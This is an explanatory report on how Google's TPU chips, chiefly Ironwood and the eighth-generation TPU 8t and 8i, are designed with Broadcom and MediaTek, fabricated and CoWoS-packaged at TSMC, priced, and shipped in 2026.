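# How Google's TPUs are designed, fabricated and packaged: Broadcom, MediaTek and TSMC

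## How Ironwood is designed, fabricated and packaged

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers and adders in which each cell passes its result directly to a neighbouring cell, so the chip uses little time or energy fetching numbers from memory between steps. A TPU is less versatile than Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) but more efficient at the work it suits. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents TPUs to outside customers, including the AI company Anthropic.

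Google began the TPU programme after realising in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres to deploy AI at any scale, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It revealed the first TPU in May 2016. Google has no chip factory. The American company Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a design that a factory can build, and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), builds it.

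Google announced Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers that November. Each chip has a theoretical peak of 4,614 trillion operations a second (4,614 teraflops) on 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), and half that on 16-bit numbers. It carries 192 GB of HBM3E, a recent version of high-bandwidth memory, and reads from it at 7.37 terabytes a second. A dedicated network can connect up to 9,216 chips in a group that Google calls a pod. These figures come from Google Cloud's official specification, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*.

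### From architecture to physical design

According to the research group Epoch AI, Google designs the high-level architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design, handles supply logistics and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom at a price that includes Broadcom's margin.

TPU architects decide how many systolic arrays the chip contains, how large they are, how much memory it has and how many links connect it to other chips. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asking TPU engineers directly for the features a Gemini model needs. The architects must still guess what future models will look like, because an accelerator takes two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*,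 a retrospective by Google's own engineers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). Google has responded by changing the design little. The block diagram of the second-generation TPU still applies to Ironwood, and most of the gains have come from more and larger copies of the same parts.

Physical design turns that plan into a chip layout. Engineers place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, check that signals arrive on time and that no region overheats, and make the layout follow TSMC's rules for the chosen process. The foundry uses the resulting files to make masks, the stencils for printing each layer.

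Broadcom also contributes its own circuits. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for fiscal 2025, describes a platform that uses advanced packaging to integrate a customer's logic with high-bandwidth memory, processor cores and serialiser/deserialiser (SerDes) circuits. A SerDes converts many slow parallel signals into one very fast stream and back again, and every link that carries data off the chip needs one. A finished TPU therefore probably mixes Google's architecture with Broadcom's intellectual property, so Google could not simply take the complete design to another supplier.

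The division of work between Google and Broadcom is less clear than the summary suggests. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, listed AI-based design of arithmetic circuits and optimisation of the floor plan among the chip's features. Floor planning is part of physical design, so Google evidently does some physical design itself or works on it jointly with Broadcom. Patel and colleagues call Broadcom the TPU's co-designer, which seems a fairer description.

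The commercial relationship is better documented. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed with its regulator in April, records a long-term agreement "to develop and supply" future generations of TPUs. A separate agreement, which could run through 2031, covers networking and other components for Google's AI racks.

### How the partnership began

Broadcom's part in the TPU goes back to Avago, a chipmaker that agreed to buy Broadcom in 2015 and took its name. In late 2013 Avago moved to buy LSI, whose custom-chip division combined the older groups of LSI Logic and Agere, according to *Broadcom’s Google TPU Revenue Explosion, Networking Boom, VMWare Integration* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023). Such a division designs chips for outside customers and builds its own circuits into them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) dates the collaboration with Google to 2014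 and counts seven generations of jointly designed TPUs since.

Google probably chose not to work alone because in 2013 it was a software company that urgently needed hardware, and Avago had just acquired a team that already knew how to take a customer's logic through to production. High-speed SerDes circuits take years to develop and must work first time on each new process. A supplier can spread that cost across many customers, while a company developing them for one chip would bear it all. Broadcom also orders from TSMC on a larger scale than Google's early volumes would have justified.

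Amazon, by contrast, bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and brought more of the work in-house. This has reduced what it pays outside design firms, but Epoch AI notes that it still uses two, Marvell and Alchip.

The table lists the main generations. Google published the process nodes of the first four in its research papers. The nodes for later chips come from analysts and the trade press. Patel and colleagues, for example, put both the v5p and the v6e on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5.

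| Generation | Year | Main purpose | Process node | Design partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2016 | Inference (running trained models) | 28 nm | Broadcom |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | Training | 16 nm | Broadcom |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | Training | 16 nm | Broadcom |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | Training | 7 nm | Broadcom |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | Low-cost inference | Not disclosed | Broadcom |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | Training | N5 (reported) | Broadcom |
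| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | Inference | N5 (reported) | Broadcom |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | Training and inference | N3P (reported) | Broadcom; MediaTek also reported |

### Two compute dies in one package

Ironwood is the first TPU with two compute dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and it is called a chiplet when it shares a package with others. Each of Ironwood's compute chiplets has one TensorCore (the block with the systolic arrays), two SparseCores for irregular memory lookups, and a connection to 96 GB of memory. The link between the two chiplets is six times as fast as a single link between separate chips. The pair appears to software as two devices, whereas the v4 and v5p each appeared as one.

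Google Cloud says that using more than one die makes manufacturing cheaper and more efficient. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) also cites the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is about 850 square millimetres. A design that needs more silicon than that has to use more than one die.

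Smaller dies also waste less silicon. If defects land at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is roughly e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would have no defects, compared with about 67% of dies half that size. The factory can test the small dies separately and pair the good ones, so each defect wastes half as much silicon. Google also gave Ironwood's matrix unit a spare row that can replace a faulty one, and added repair circuits to the logic to raise the yield.

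Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy showed that the package holds the logic chiplets, a SerDes chiplet and eight stacks of HBM3E, each eight memory dies high. In April 2025, The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) used photographs to identify two compute chiplets in the centre, four memory stacks on each side, and three smaller pieces along the top edge, which it took to be input/output dies. It estimated that the silicon in the middle slightly exceeds the reticle limit in total. Google's account and the photographs agree on the main parts, but the exact number of input/output dies is an interpretation of the photographs.

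### The process node and MediaTek's part

Google has published a good deal about Ironwood's performance but very little about how TSMC makes it. Jouppi and colleagues give 16 nanometres for the TPU v2 and only "finer geometries" for later chips. Ironwood is usually said to use N3P, an improved version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but this comes from the trade press. Tom's Hardware names N3P, while TrendForce's *Google’s First Arm-Based CPU Axion Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (2025) cites the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times for a 3-nanometre process without specifying the variant. A 3-nanometre process seems well supported and N3P is plausible, but Google has not confirmed N3P.

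The evidence that MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, worked on Ironwood is weaker. Tom's Hardware describes the chip as co-developed with Broadcom and MediaTek. Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka* gives the most detailed account, saying that MediaTek designs the input/output modules and SerDes interfaces and coordinates production with TSMC. But Peddie also credits Broadcom with SerDes interfaces and coordinating fabrication, and dates Ironwood's debut to 2026, though Google had already supplied the chip to customers by then. He links MediaTek mainly to a cheaper variant, the "TPUv7e", which does not appear in Google's specifications.

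TrendForce names only Broadcom as Google's partner on Ironwood. Claims that MediaTek also worked on it may stem from early reports about a later chip. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* names MediaTek as the design partner for the eighth-generation inference chip. MediaTek's role in Ironwood is best treated as unconfirmed until Google or MediaTek clarifies it.

### Fabrication, testing and dicing

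Once Broadcom has delivered the design and placed the order, TSMC starts processing wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. It builds the transistors and then the wiring above them, layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits material, prints a pattern through a mask with ultraviolet light, etches away the unwanted material and polishes the surface flat. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles. One finished wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer costs around $20,000.

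Testing starts before the wafer is cut. Fine probes touch each die's contacts to run electrical checks, and the factory records which dies pass. A saw or laser then separates the dies. This testing matters more for a chip like Ironwood than for a simple one because an undetected bad die will be packaged with expensive good parts.

Broadcom, not Google, is TSMC's customer of record for Ironwood. TSMC supplied about 95% of Broadcom's wafers in fiscal 2025, according to a summary of Broadcom's annual report on the website Medici List. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI counts among Broadcom's production costs, along with the logic dies and the packaging.

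### CoWoS packaging

The next step joins the dies to their memory. TSMC's method for this is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Google has not said which technique Ironwood uses, but Epoch AI assumes CoWoS in its TPU cost estimates, and Tom's Hardware reports that every custom AI chip in its survey, including Ironwood, depends on it.

Ironwood needs fast memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. The chip can perform 4,614 trillion operations a second but read only 7.37 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it must perform about 626 operations on each byte or the units will sit idle. Large language models often fall far short of that when they generate text, because they read through billions of stored weights to produce each word, so memory speed limits how fast they run. Google ran into this limit early with the TPU v1, which used ordinary memory. Switching to HBM gave the v2 thirty times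 the bandwidth.

HBM is fast because it moves data over many connections at once. Each HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, so Ironwood's eight stacks have 8,192, each carrying about 7.2 billion bits a second. An ordinary circuit board cannot fit that many wires into such a small space, and sending signals farther would use far more power, so the memory has to sit millimetres from the processor, on something with much finer wiring than a board.

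That something is the interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring beneath the dies. In the original form of CoWoS the work runs as follows:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, with fine wiring on top and vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, running down through the silicon.
2. Machines place the tested compute dies, input/output dies and HBM stacks on that wafer and bond them through thousands of microscopic solder bumps. This is the "chip-on-wafer" stage.
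3. The factory fills the gaps with resin, encases the parts in a moulding compound and thins the wafer from below until the vertical connections are exposed.
4. It cuts the wafer into separate modules, each a complete set of processor and memory.
5. It mounts each module on a substrate, a larger board whose coarser wiring leads out to the system's circuit board. A lid or stiffener keeps the assembly flat.

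Once the parts are bonded and sealed in resin, a failed memory stack can't be replaced economically. A failed packaging attempt can therefore scrap the attached die and memory as well, which Epoch AI's cost model takes into account. The risk compounds with the number of parts. Suppose each of Ironwood's two compute dies and eight memory stacks bonded successfully 99% of the time. Only about 90 packages in 100 would be good, and each failed package could waste up to nine working parts. At 99.9% per part, only about one package in 100 would fail. Small improvements in bonding are therefore valuable, but a packaging line takes time to achieve them.

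CoWoS comes in several versions. CoWoS-S uses one continuous piece of silicon as the interposer, which provides excellent wiring. However, TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to make an interposer larger than the reticle limit, and a big, thin sheet of silicon warps and cracks easily. CoWoS-L replaces most of that silicon with a moulded organic layer and embeds small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need the finest connections. This allows larger packages and avoids the cost of one huge interposer, but TSMC has to position the bridges precisely and control materials that expand at different rates as they heat up. Intel's rival method, EMIB, embeds similar bridges in the substrate. Google has not said in its published material on Ironwood which version of CoWoS the chip uses.

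### Final test, delivery and production time

Chips are tested again after packaging. Ironwood has a test engine built into its matrix unit, which runs realistic workloads during manufacturing and again during burn-in at the data centre, when chips are run hard to expose early failures. Jouppi and colleagues explain that this catches chips that pass conventional structural tests but still compute wrong answers. Such errors are dangerous in training because they make the model worse without causing a crash. The engine also keeps checking chips in service.

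Broadcom has not published who performs final assembly and test for TPUs, or where it hands them over to the customer. Across all its products, it uses TSMC, ASE, Foxconn, Amkor and SPIL, according to Medici List. For most of its products, the transfer of title and control to the customer takes place in Penang, Malaysia, according to *Segment Information*, an extract from Broadcom's annual report on edgar.tools. It is unclear whether this is also true of TPUs.

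After delivery, four Ironwood packages go on each board and 64 into each rack. Google can start using a rack as soon as its chips and cables are installed, because optical switches connect the racks and can route around missing ones. With the TPU v3, Google had to wait for all 1,024 chips in a pod, so one late component delayed the whole pod. Google is no longer the only buyer. Patel and colleagues report that Broadcom will sell finished Ironwood racks directly to Anthropic.

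Epoch AI estimates that a finished accelerator ships about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) after its logic wafer is completed. Packaging begins about 8 weeks (range 6 to 10) before shipment, and wafer testing and dicing take up most of the time between wafer completion and packaging. Epoch AI applies these averages to AI chips from several companies, so Ironwood's times may differ.

Wafer fabrication comes before all of this. TSMC doesn't publish how long it takes for Ironwood, but the industry's rule of thumb for an advanced process is three to four months, sometimes longer. Together the stages take five to six months, so a wafer that TSMC starts in January becomes a finished TPU in June or July. Broadcom must secure the wafers, memory and packaging capacity well before then.

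## How the eighth generation was divided between Broadcom and MediaTek

Google's most likely reason for bringing in a second design partner is the price it pays Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays $9,800 to $14,700 for it, with a median of $12,000. At the median, Broadcom's gross profit is more than half of the price.

### Broadcom's margin

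Neither company publishes the price. Epoch AI adds up the production costs (logic dies, memory, packaging, power hardware, circuit board and assembly) and then applies an estimate of Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after those costs:

price = cost / (1 − margin)

The table applies the formula to both ends of Epoch AI's cost range.

| Gross margin | Price if the chip costs $4,600 | Price if the chip costs $5,500 |
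|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9,200 | $11,000 |
| 60% | $11,500 | $13,750 |
| 65% | about $13,140 | about $15,710 |

The price estimate depends heavily on Broadcom's margin, which the company does not disclose. Assuming a margin of 65% instead of 50% raises the price by 43%. Epoch AI considers 60% the most likely figure. It also cites outside estimates of $8,000 to $13,000 for the price of Ironwood. At $8,000, Broadcom's margin would be only about 37%, which is hard to reconcile with anything the company has told investors.

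In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn about the same gross margin as the company as a whole, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom acknowledged that their margin was lower than that. When an analyst suggested 45% to 50% on the earnings call for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Tan firmly rejected the figure and said AI margins would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of the semiconductor business, which had a gross margin of 68% that quarter. Epoch AI takes this to mean 60% to 65%.

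Tan had an obvious interest in giving a high number, and the September 2026 earnings call suggested a lower one. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026), growing sales of XPUs, Broadcom's term for custom AI accelerators, weighed on the company's overall margin because its other products have higher margins. A TPU margin of around 60% is compatible with both calls.

CRN also reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers. If that includes HBM, Google pays for the memory separately, and Epoch AI's cost figure overstates what Broadcom spends on each chip.

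Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* cites an estimate by Vivek Arya of Bank of America that using two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30%. On a $12,000 chip, that would save $3,600, or $3.6 billion for every million chips. But if the new partner's production costs were the same as Broadcom's, a price of $8,400 would leave it a gross margin of only about 40%, so the full 30% looks optimistic. Google would probably benefit even from a smaller discount, because a working alternative gives it more leverage in negotiations with Broadcom.

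### Two chips for two kinds of work

Google announced the eighth generation on 22 April 2026 as two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Earlier generations had roughly alternated between the two purposes. Producing two designs at once made the work easy to divide, because each partner could take a whole chip.

The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware and StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*, with Ironwood for comparison.

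| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training and inference | Training | Inference |
| TensorCores | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| HBM3E memory | 192 GB in 8 stacks | 216 GB in 6 stacks | 288 GB in 8 stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.4 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip (SRAM) | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak operations per second | 4.6 quadrillion (8-bit) | 12.6 quadrillion (4-bit) | 10.1 quadrillion (4-bit) |
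| Largest directly linked group | 9,216 chips | 9,600 chips | 1,152 chips (1,024 active) |

Training works on large batches of data, so a training chip can reuse each number it reads many times, whereas memory speed limits text generation. The 8i therefore trades some arithmetic speed for faster memory. It can perform about 587 operations for every 4-bit number it reads from memory, compared with about 965 for the 8t. Its larger SRAM can hold much of the KV cache, the stored results from earlier words that a language model uses to generate each new one.

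The two chips also use different networks. The 8t keeps the 3D torus of earlier TPUs, a grid whose edges wrap around, which suits the regular exchanges between neighbouring chips during training. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route goes halfway around a ring in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. The 8i's new Boardfly network cuts that to seven. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, which may have to send each word to chips anywhere in the group.

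For manufacturing, the important point is that the inference chip is the bigger package. It has more memory stacks and twice as many TensorCores.

### Which partner designs which chip

The best evidence indicates that Broadcom designs the inference chip, the 8i, and MediaTek designs the training chip, the 8t. Most press reports in spring 2026 reversed the two. The Next Web and Tom's Hardware did so, as did Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips*, which appeared before the launch.

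Google has not confirmed how the work was divided between Broadcom and MediaTek. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company's launch announcement, Amin Vahdat credits Google DeepMind with helping to design both chips but names no outside partner. Google's Hot Chips presentation, as covered in ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), does not name one either. Information about MediaTek's role comes from analysts and the press.

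The first direct evidence came from Tan, who said on the September call that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i. A chief executive's statement to investors is a far better source than an unattributed report from before the launch. Tan did not identify the designer of the 8t in that statement. The evidence for that comes from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who surveys Asian suppliers. 凤凰网's *郭明錤：谷歌TPU借OpenAI、Anthropic订单扩大业务，出货能见度已看到2029年* (2026), a Chinese news report of 16 November, reports that Kuo described the 8t as MediaTek's design and the 8i as Broadcom's.

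The code names may explain the mix-up. BestHub's *Why Google’s Split 8th‑Gen TPU Could Out‑Earn General‑Purpose GPUs* describes Broadcom's Sunfish as having two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and MediaTek's Zebrafish as having one compute die and six stacks. BestHub is a weak source, but its descriptions match the chips Google later presented, with the labels swapped. At Hot Chips, Google showed that the 8t is the smaller chip, with six stacks, and the 8i is the larger one, with eight.

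So the early reports may have matched each code name to the right company but the wrong product. Reporters who knew of one large chip and one small, cheap one could easily have assumed that the large one was for training. On this reading, Sunfish is the 8i and Zebrafish is the 8t. This is an inference from the hardware, and many articles still use the code names the other way round. Kuo uses a third name, Whalefish, for the 8i Max, a more expensive version of Broadcom's chip.

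### The process node

Vahdat promised general availability of the eighth generation in 2026, and Broadcom began shipping the 8i in the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026. An advanced chip takes five to six months to make, so TSMC must have started the wafers for those chips by about the beginning of March. The Next Web reported in spring that both eighth-generation chips would use TSMC's 2-nanometre process and arrive in late 2027, but that date is wrong.

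The node is harder to establish, because heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) gives the correct year but reports 2-nanometre compute dies. Tom's Hardware puts both chips on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family. The investment bank Morgan Stanley also describes MediaTek's design work for Google as 3-nanometre, according to Zhitong Finance's *MediaTek is worried about suppressing Broadcom (AVGO.US) stock prices* (2026). The same article mentions 2-nanometre TPUs from MediaTek separately, so the 2-nanometre reports may concern a later generation. N3 is better supported for the 8t and 8i, though Google has not confirmed it.

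### Broadcom's contracts with Google and Anthropic

The 2031 date in Broadcom's April 2026 filing applies to the agreement on rack components, although news coverage usually says that the separate TPU agreement secures Broadcom's role until then. The TPU agreement also did not prevent Google from signing a custom-chip deal with Marvell, another American company, four months later.

Anthropic has become almost as important to Broadcom as Google. In December 2025 Tan disclosed that Anthropic had placed two orders for Ironwood racks, worth $10 billion and $11 billion. The April filing added about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic from 2027. (AI companies often measure orders by the electricity the hardware will draw.) According to CRN, the plan had grown by September to 1 gigawatt of Ironwood in 2026 and 5 gigawatts of the TPU 8i in 2027, and Anthropic could add another 10 gigawatts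 in 2028. Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027, ahead of Google.

These plans depend on things Broadcom doesn't control, because Anthropic needs finished data centres, electricity and a great deal of borrowed money. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, and it closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Tan told analysts that Broadcom could ship significantly more chips than it forecasts, but he worries about whether customers can install them on time.

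Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt may also fall, even if the number of TPUs stays the same. Dolphin Research's *AVGO* (2026), a note for investors, lists as a risk that Anthropic is moving from buying complete racks to buying only the chips.

### Kuo's report of a cut in 2027

On 20 November 2026, Kuo reported that Google had reduced its planned 2027 shipments of the 8i series by about 1 million chips, mostly the 8i Max. 东方财富网's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* (2026) puts the cut at about 20% of the series' shipments for the year. Kuo also expected Google to order more of MediaTek's 8t, but the details were not final.

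The wording doesn't make clear whether the 20% is a share of Google's original plan or its new one. If it is a share of the original plan, Google went from 5 million chips to 4 million. If it is a share of the new plan, Google went from 6 million to 5 million.

Kuo's finding comes from a supply-chain survey, and neither Google nor Broadcom had confirmed it by early December. Kuo's explanation is plausible. Google has said repeatedly in recent months that it puts developing frontier models first when computing power is scarce, and with chips and electricity both limited, that would favour the training chip. On this account, Google changed the mix of chips to meet its own needs, and Broadcom lost out because it designs the 8i. If Broadcom had designed the training chip, as the spring reports said, the same decision would have helped it.

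At Ironwood's estimated price, a million chips would be worth about $12 billion to Broadcom. The figure could be higher because the cut falls mainly on the expensive version. But Broadcom said in September that demand exceeded what it could supply in 2027, so it may be able to sell some of the freed capacity to another customer.

中财网's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026) attributes a fall of about 12% in Broadcom's shares to the report. The shares apparently fell on the day Kuo published. The Nasdaq index lost more than 5% that day and Nvidia more than 14%, so Broadcom's fall is a poor measure of how seriously investors took the survey.

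### Later generations and Marvell

MediaTek's position looks stronger after the eighth generation. The brokerage GF Securities reported in July that Google had chosen MediaTek over Broadcom and Qualcomm for the ninth-generation TPU, code-named Triggerfish, according to Zhitong Finance. In November, Kuo called MediaTek Google's exclusive design supplier after v9. Kuo also said Google had replaced its earlier plans for the tenth generation with a chip called Quillfish, which MediaTek would design for production in 2029.

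If that is right, Broadcom's problem starts in 2028, when Kuo expects Google to begin relying mainly on the v9 for its own computing while the eighth generation goes to outside customers. OpenAI would buy the 8t, and Anthropic would buy or rent the 8i. Broadcom would still sell large numbers of TPUs, but mostly for Anthropic.

Other reports are hard to reconcile with an exclusive role for MediaTek. Broadcom has its own agreement to develop future TPUs. 郑 (2026), in *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, mentions a rumour that Google will invite AMD to work on the tenth generation. In August, Marvell disclosed agreements with Google that cover inference accelerators as well as storage, network and memory controllers. MediaTek could design the main TPU while Marvell supplies the chips around it, but an inference accelerator from Marvell might well compete with both Broadcom and MediaTek.

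The Marvell deal is much better documented than the plans for v9 and v10. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026) reports that Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58.97 million of its shares at a fixed price of $206.58 each, or about $12.18 billion in total. A small part vests in the first year. The rest vests in 240 steps through fiscal 2033, one for every $500 million of custom-product revenue that Google generates for Marvell. Google would have to generate $120 billion of this revenue to collect every share, but it has not committed to spending that much.

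### How much Broadcom stands to lose

Broadcom is losing its exclusive position, as Tan has acknowledged. According to Zhitong Finance, Broadcom confirmed for the first time at its June 2026 earnings call that Google was looking for other chip suppliers. Pessimistic investors expect Broadcom's share of TPUs to fall from around 95% in 2026 to 80% in 2027 and 65% in 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects MediaTek to account for about 26% of shipments of custom AI server chips by 2028, second only to Broadcom.

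Morgan Stanley replied on 14 July that MediaTek's involvement is "real but not disruptive". Its analyst Joseph Moore expects Broadcom to keep about 80% of TPUs for a long time. He argues that Broadcom's design platform is hard to replace quickly, that MediaTek faces packaging risks, and that Broadcom has already secured HBM, so the savings from MediaTek may not materialise. Tan later said that Broadcom does not supply memory, which is hard to reconcile with the HBM argument. Morningstar's *Broadcom* also forecasts that the company will keep most TPU volume for at least five years. Both firms were recommending Broadcom's shares at the time.

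An 80% share for Broadcom already looks too high for 2027, based on Kuo's estimates. Four days before reporting the cut, Kuo estimated that Google would ship 8 to 9 million TPUs in total that year. If 4 or 5 million of them are 8i chips, Broadcom's share would be between 44% and 63%, not counting any Ironwood chips it is still delivering. Its share of revenue would probably be higher, because the 8i is the larger chip.

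Broadcom could sell more TPUs even with a smaller share. If its share fell from 95% to 65%, total TPU sales would have to grow by only 46% for Broadcom to sell as many as before. Kuo expects more growth than that between 2027 and 2028 alone.

Broadcom's forecasts are consistent with this. In September it projected AI revenue of $58 billion in fiscal 2026, about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, and said it had secured the supply to reach those figures. But these forecasts cover all of Broadcom's AI customers and include networking equipment. OpenAI's chip, Jalapeno, accounts for a growing share of the revenue, and Morgan Stanley expects TPUs to fall to around 60% of Broadcom's AI revenue. So Broadcom could meet its forecasts while losing much of Google's own business, and the forecasts end just as the v9 is due to become Google's main chip.

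## How many TPUs are made and how much packaging capacity they take

Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes TPU sales volumes, so outsiders estimate them from Broadcom's AI revenue. On that basis, Broadcom shipped about 1.7 million TPUs in the first three quarters of 2026, well behind the pace most analysts forecast for the year.

### How outsiders count TPUs

Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's AI revenue, removes networking equipment, takes the share that comes from TPUs and divides by an average price:

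chips = AI revenue × (1 − networking share) × TPU share ÷ average price

For the fiscal quarter that ended in early May 2026, Broadcom told investors to expect $10.7 billion of AI revenue, about 40% of it from networking. That leaves about $6.42 billion for custom chips. Epoch AI assumes TPUs brought in 85% of this, or about $5.46 billion.

The 85% figure is a judgement, and it is getting harder to make. In 2024 Broadcom had two main customers for custom chips, Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, so analysts could subtract that amount and attribute the rest to Google. Broadcom now has six custom-chip customers, including OpenAI.

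The average price is also uncertain because it depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates the price of Ironwood at about $12,000 and the older v6e at about $4,100, so the same revenue could represent almost three times as many v6e chips.

Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. The estimate consists of 310,000 Ironwood chips and 131,000 v6e chips. Dividing $5.46 billion by 441,000 gives about $12,400 a chip, which is too high for a quarter in which about 30% of the chips were v6e. The revenue and chip figures cover different periods because Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about two months before the matching calendar quarters. The first calendar quarter therefore includes January from one fiscal quarter and February and March from the next. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also assumes a constant rate of sales within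 each period, which puts some chips in the wrong quarter when sales are growing quickly.

Rack sales now also complicate estimates of TPU volumes from Broadcom's revenue. A finished rack contains much more than TPUs, so dividing Broadcom's rack revenue from Anthropic by the price of a bare chip would overestimate the number of TPUs.

### Shipments so far in 2026

Epoch AI's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh You, November) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, and each Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3. The third-quarter chips average 2.5, which is consistent with Broadcom having started to ship the faster TPU 8i.

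Broadcom's results support a figure of this size. Its AI revenue was $16.7 billion in the quarter that ended on 2 August, and custom chips made up 73% of it, according to CRN. If TPUs again made up 85% of custom-chip revenue and cost $12,000 each, Broadcom sold about 860,000 TPUs that quarter.

A 65% rise to 800,000 chips in the third quarter implies about 485,000 in the second. With the 441,000 from the first, the total for the three quarters is about 1.73 million.

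Most forecasts for 2026 are more than twice that. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) reports that Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS expected Broadcom to ship 3.7 million. *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, a note for investors, gives about 4.3 million for all Google TPUs. Duprey's *Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (2026) reports that GF Securities expected 4.5 million as recently as August. But the research firm Fubon predicted that a packaging shortage would keep shipments below the mainstream forecasts, according to Zuhair's *Google's TPUs May Deliver 'Impressive' Performance*, which gives no figure.

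To reach the UBS forecast, Broadcom would have to ship almost 2 million TPUs in the fourth quarter, two and a half times as many as in the third. To reach GF Securities' forecast, Broadcom and MediaTek together would have to ship 2.8 million that quarter. In September Broadcom forecast that its AI revenue would grow by only 30% in the fiscal quarter that ended in early November. The year's total would be about 2.8 million TPUs if shipments grew by 30%, or about 3 million if they grew by 65% again.

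Broadcom's forecast for the whole fiscal year supports the same conclusion. In September it projected $58 billion of AI revenue for the year to early November 2026. If 70% of that comes from custom chips, TPUs account for 85% of custom-chip revenue, and each TPU brings in $12,000, the forecast implies 2.9 million TPUs.

### Why the forecasts are higher

MediaTek's chips explain little of the gap. The UBS forecast covers only Broadcom, so MediaTek's output doesn't affect it. GF Securities includes MediaTek's chips, but few could have reached Google by autumn. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t, although work on the 8t had started earlier. Tan was talking about a competitor, but the remark also supports Kuo's account of which company designed which chip.

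Timing could explain more of the gap with UBS. Analysts sometimes forecast output from a company's orders for packaging, which takes place about eight weeks before a chip ships. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, two-thirds of the chips shipped in a quarter went into packaging in the quarter before. If Broadcom ships 1.3 million TPUs in early 2027, a count of chips entering packaging in 2026 would be about 570,000 higher than a count of chips shipped that year. That would close most of the gap, but MEXC describes the UBS figure as shipments.

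Epoch AI's prices may also be too high. One outside estimate is that Google pays $8,000 for an Ironwood. At that price, the same revenue would mean 50% more chips, but Broadcom's comments on its margins make that low a price unlikely.

SemiAnalysis divides Anthropic's commitment of more than a million TPUs into about 400,000 bought directly and 600,000 rented through Google Cloud. Google has to buy the rented chips first, so adding Anthropic's million to Google's purchases counts 600,000 chips twice. A forecast of Google's purchases alone would miss the 400,000 that Anthropic buys directly.

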